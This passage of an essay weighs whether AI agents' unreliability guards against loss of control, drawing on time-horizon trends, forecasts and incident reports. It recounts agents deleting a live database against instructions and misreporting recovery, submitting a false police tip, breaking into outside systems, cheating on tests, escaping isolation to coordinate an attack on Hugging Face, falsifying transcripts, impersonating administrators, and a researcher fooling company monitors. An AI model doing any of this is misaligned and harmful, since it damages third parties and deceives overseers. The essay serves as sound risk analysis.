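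Statisticians have since tested whether the growth is an artefact of METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress just after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, look less impressive. It has little effect on how impressive the growth since early 2025 looks, because the best agents already had horizons above 30 minutes by then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but warn that tasks longer than those now available might not follow the same pattern.

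ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked instead at errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current rate that would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, a possibility that remains untested.

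### Real work and judgement

The writer Ramez Naam makes a more damaging criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. METR had not measured all the latest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Extrapolating the METR trend to the best model of early September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes.

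Naam responds to three objections: that the index may be a poor choice, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that figure compares estimates for the same models. Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's model, that would cut its 80% horizon to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 19.5% were impossible, the horizon would be cut 33-fold, which would explain the entire gap.

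A comparison at 50% success is less sensitive to impossible tasks and needs no index. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of internal tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a week of work. The gap is still more than tenfold, so Naam's main point holds. METR has long said that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole, and the companies' data suggest the difference is very large.

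Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts is harder to accept in full. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's original trend. Naam's evidence of slow growth is about the length of task agents could complete 80% of the time, and it covers only June to October. Both can be true if agents are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks but only slowly becoming reliable at them. In that case, METR would be wrong to expect the same growth at every level of reliability, and critics could reasonably expect the last few nines of reliability to take longer than the calculation above implies.

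METR's November tests also showed a weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results.

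The models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". However, two ratings a year apart do not establish a trend. A design can also evidently be borderline acceptable without being useful.

### What the forecasters expect

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known forecasts of rapid progress, described unreliable agents in 2025, followed by the automation of AI research and then superintelligence in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Because the scenario predicted the failures described in the previous section, those failures are not evidence against it.

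Progress at first fell behind AI 2027's forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster.

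By August, the group had doubts about relying on METR's chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

METR then examined Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) takes this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the same team's most aggressive model had put the probability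 of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They made this large revision mostly in response to one report, so the forecast depends heavily on METR being right.

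Outsiders can't easily check whether the incompetence is likely to last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

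Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress, rather than an acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters because a single jump might never recur, whereas research that speeds itself up could keep accelerating.

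Ege Erdil, who helped make the best-developed case for slower progress, has also moved his forecast earlier. He left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for agents. In 2025 he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected full automation in 2045 or later. They argued that computing power drives most AI progress and cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long, and that automated researchers would still have to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments. Erdil's median forecast is now 2040.

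METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against Erdil's view. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part Erdil would most need to see. A doubling of the pace today also doesn't rule out a shortage of chips later.

### Would people notice in time?

Critics can say the warning has already come. METR published its first chart in March 2025, and anyone who followed it knew that agents were improving quickly. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start a campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

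The time left to act could still be short. If the best agent's 50% time horizon is now a working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year in about 20 months. At the original rate, this would take more than three years. These estimates apply to well-specified technical tasks, and agents would take longer to reach the same horizon on messy work.

Measurement can also fall behind. METR added no models to its chart between May and November 2026, long enough for horizons to more than triple at the current rate. The chart covers only public models, while companies use stronger ones internally. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Six months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The two findings are compatible because they concern different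 models and research can accelerate long before it is fully automated. But the reassuring assessment of one model was soon a poor guide to what the company's newer models were doing.

Uneven progress makes the warning even less useful. Hacking is easy to score, but staying hidden also takes judgement, which is hard to verify. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such abilities to remain difficult to establish. People could therefore see agents getting better at breaking out long before they could tell how well those agents would survive outside.

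## Can an agent that often fails still do serious harm?

The first premise of the incompetence argument is that serious loss of control requires an agent to carry out long, hard plans reliably. Whether that is true depends mostly on what the agent loses when an attempt fails.

### When does unreliability protect people?

The 37% chance of completing 100 essential steps, each at 99% reliability, is for a single attempt. If *n* agents try independently and each has a chance *s* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If each agent has a 1% chance, 69 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 700 attempts give 99.9%. A single agent would almost certainly fail a plan of 500 steps at 99% reliability each, but if 700 agents tried it independently, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded.

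These results assume the attempts are independent. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so all 700 may fail at the same step.

The formula also ignores the risk of getting caught. Suppose the agents try one after another, and each failure has a chance *d* of alerting someone who then shuts them all down. The chance that one succeeds before that happens is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*). For agents that succeed on 1% of attempts, this gives:

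| Chance that a failure raises the alarm | Chance that an agent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

The agents are equally incompetent in every row. Their unreliability protects people when one error ends the plan, but it hardly protects them when failures do little to set the agent back and nobody notices them.

Critics can fairly reply that a break-in needs only one success, whereas strict loss of control requires the agent to keep succeeding without a break. An escaped agent with a 1% chance of discovery each day would have a 2.6% chance of going undiscovered for a year. Spreading copies across many computers would improve those odds, but only if finding one copy did not lead investigators to the others. So the first premise is much more plausible for a long-lasting escape than for a single damaging attack.

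### Accidents

An agent can also do harm without any plan. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

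The agent needed almost no skill to do this because it already had access to the live data, and a more reliable agent would have been safer.

By 2026, agents had caused accidents on other people's websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, and bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

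In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in the police tip form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October.

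Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence makes an unreliable agent both more useful and more dangerous, because the agent keeps trying after a failure, whereas a weaker agent would have given up when it met the restriction.

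In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers and the companies deploying AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents like these, that market pressure will often give them enough reason to do so, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. Replit's separate databases fit this account well, since they are an ordinary engineering fix that protects the live data however careless the agent is. Anthropic also responded with ordinary engineering, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

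The Philadelphia case fits less well, because engineers can learn only from accidents that someone detects. Lemkin was a paying customer who noticed the damage at once and could complain publicly. The police were not customers, did not know that an AI had written to them, and depended on the developer to find out.

Anthropic had already found more serious cases in old records. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recounts that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. That is a low rate, one incident per 47,000 runs, but a company running a million such tests would still expect about 21 incidents.

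Anthropic says that in all three incidents a single copy of Claude was trying to solve the exercise it had been given and never tried to hide what it had done. Claude sometimes tried to stop the task. This supports the view that the incidents were accidents. But in an experiment by Anthropic, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Better labelling of test targets would therefore not have fully solved the problem. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

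### Will the failures of better models still be accidents?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, predict that capable AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They gave models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

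Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

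If the prediction is right, it supports the critics, since an agent that fails in a different way each time can hardly follow a long plan to escape. But incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a new model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10. Its total error falls from 0.50 to 0.15, yet its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The critical response *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that the paper switches between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the everyday one. An agent that tries 20 different tricks to reach one forbidden goal may get 20 different results, but it is coherent in the everyday sense because it keeps pursuing the same goal.

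Hägele and colleagues caution that their tasks had clear right answers. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, most errors would come from consistent pursuit of that goal as models improve. They also found that averaging several attempts made errors less random, but thought this impractical for agents acting in the world, where actions often can't be undone. Six months later, OpenAI's agents found a situation in which they could fail many times and still keep trying, and used it to pursue a badly specified goal together.

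### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into test software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

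OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators do not know.

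The trouble began when agents received impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had included by mistake. The agents started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But they wrongly concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

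The agents instead spent days trying to fool a safeguard that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although some hoped to find answers to their own tasks. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway. Agents with better judgement might have cheated quietly on the first evening and left Hugging Face alone. Poor judgement greatly increased the harm in this case, which is evidence against critics who expect it to make agents harmless.

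The attack also shows that calculations that treat attempts as independent can understate the danger. When one of the 700 agents found something out, it could tell the others, so later attempts had better odds than earlier ones. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and their failures were useful to the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The investigators concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

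The extent of the damage is harder to establish because it was outside the investigators' remit. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings says that hundreds of agents were obtaining data from Hugging Face and trying to get deeper access. OpenAI itself says that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agents belong near the top row of the table above because no alarm went off for that long.

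The investigation has limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Because there were so many transcripts, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The broad sequence of events is much more certain than figures such as the number of agents with a particular motive.

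### Bad engineering or dangerous competence?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the headlines about rogue machines missed the point. She says OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomy and intent benefits OpenAI by excusing it from responsibility and making its products look extremely powerful. McKerchar similarly calls the attack more of a "containment story" than an "attacker story", and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

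Khlaaf is very probably right about prevention. The agents were supposed to be isolated and were not, and OpenAI had chosen to run tens of thousands of them on hacking tasks with their refusals reduced. But weak containment can't be the whole explanation. In 2023, ChaosGPT had access to the open internet and instructions to destroy humanity, and it achieved nothing. The agents of 2026 achieved more because they were good at breaking into computers. Hugging Face's defences, which OpenAI was not responsible for, also failed.

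Both readings can be true. Khlaaf explains why the agents had the opportunity to break into Hugging Face, and those who stress the agents' competence explain why they were able to use it. The two sides disagree about whether the agents "wanted" anything or merely produced text that led to the break-in, but the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way.

The practical disagreement is whether companies will take basic precautions before their agents improve further. Khlaaf's diagnosis implies that someone must make them. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering others' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely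 without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious. At a Senate hearing the next day, which Sam Altman declined to attend, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Such liability would provide the incentive that was missing in Philadelphia, where the victim was not a customer.

### What could the agents still not do?

The best evidence on the severe case comes from before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored the models.

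METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

According to METR's progress report for March to June, the agents lacked strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to model adversaries, such as investigators deciding what to check next. They could still complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. This uneven profile, which the work trials also revealed, means that the agents' incompetence did offer some protection against the worst case.

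METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

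The companies' monitoring was of mixed quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Developers could inspect models' reasoning in a similar way, because the most advanced models of the time had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. Safety therefore depended partly on this readable reasoning, which developers could lose.

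METR's verdict has caveats, because any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

The July attack does not fully fit the verdict, though it does not refute it. OpenAI had started the agents on purpose, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, and most of their activity stopped when their runs ended. They did little to hide from people. Greenblatt reports that they falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts examined, but only in small tests that were easy to notice, and the investigators did not see them alter the original records. Yet 700 agents working together is not a small operation, and the attack came only two months after METR published its report.

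Other incidents suggest that agents have begun to attempt crude deception. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in May to use as a message board and made edits under a name that looked almost identical to an administrator's. Agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to manipulate people. A look-alike username might fool a casual reader, but the kind of investigation METR had in mind would expose it.

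METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second report appears to have come out by early December. Its reviews since then have been narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight", since they saw only Anthropic's internal report and the company could veto publication. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review concerns research automation and does not assess whether today's agents could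 survive a serious attempt to shut them down.
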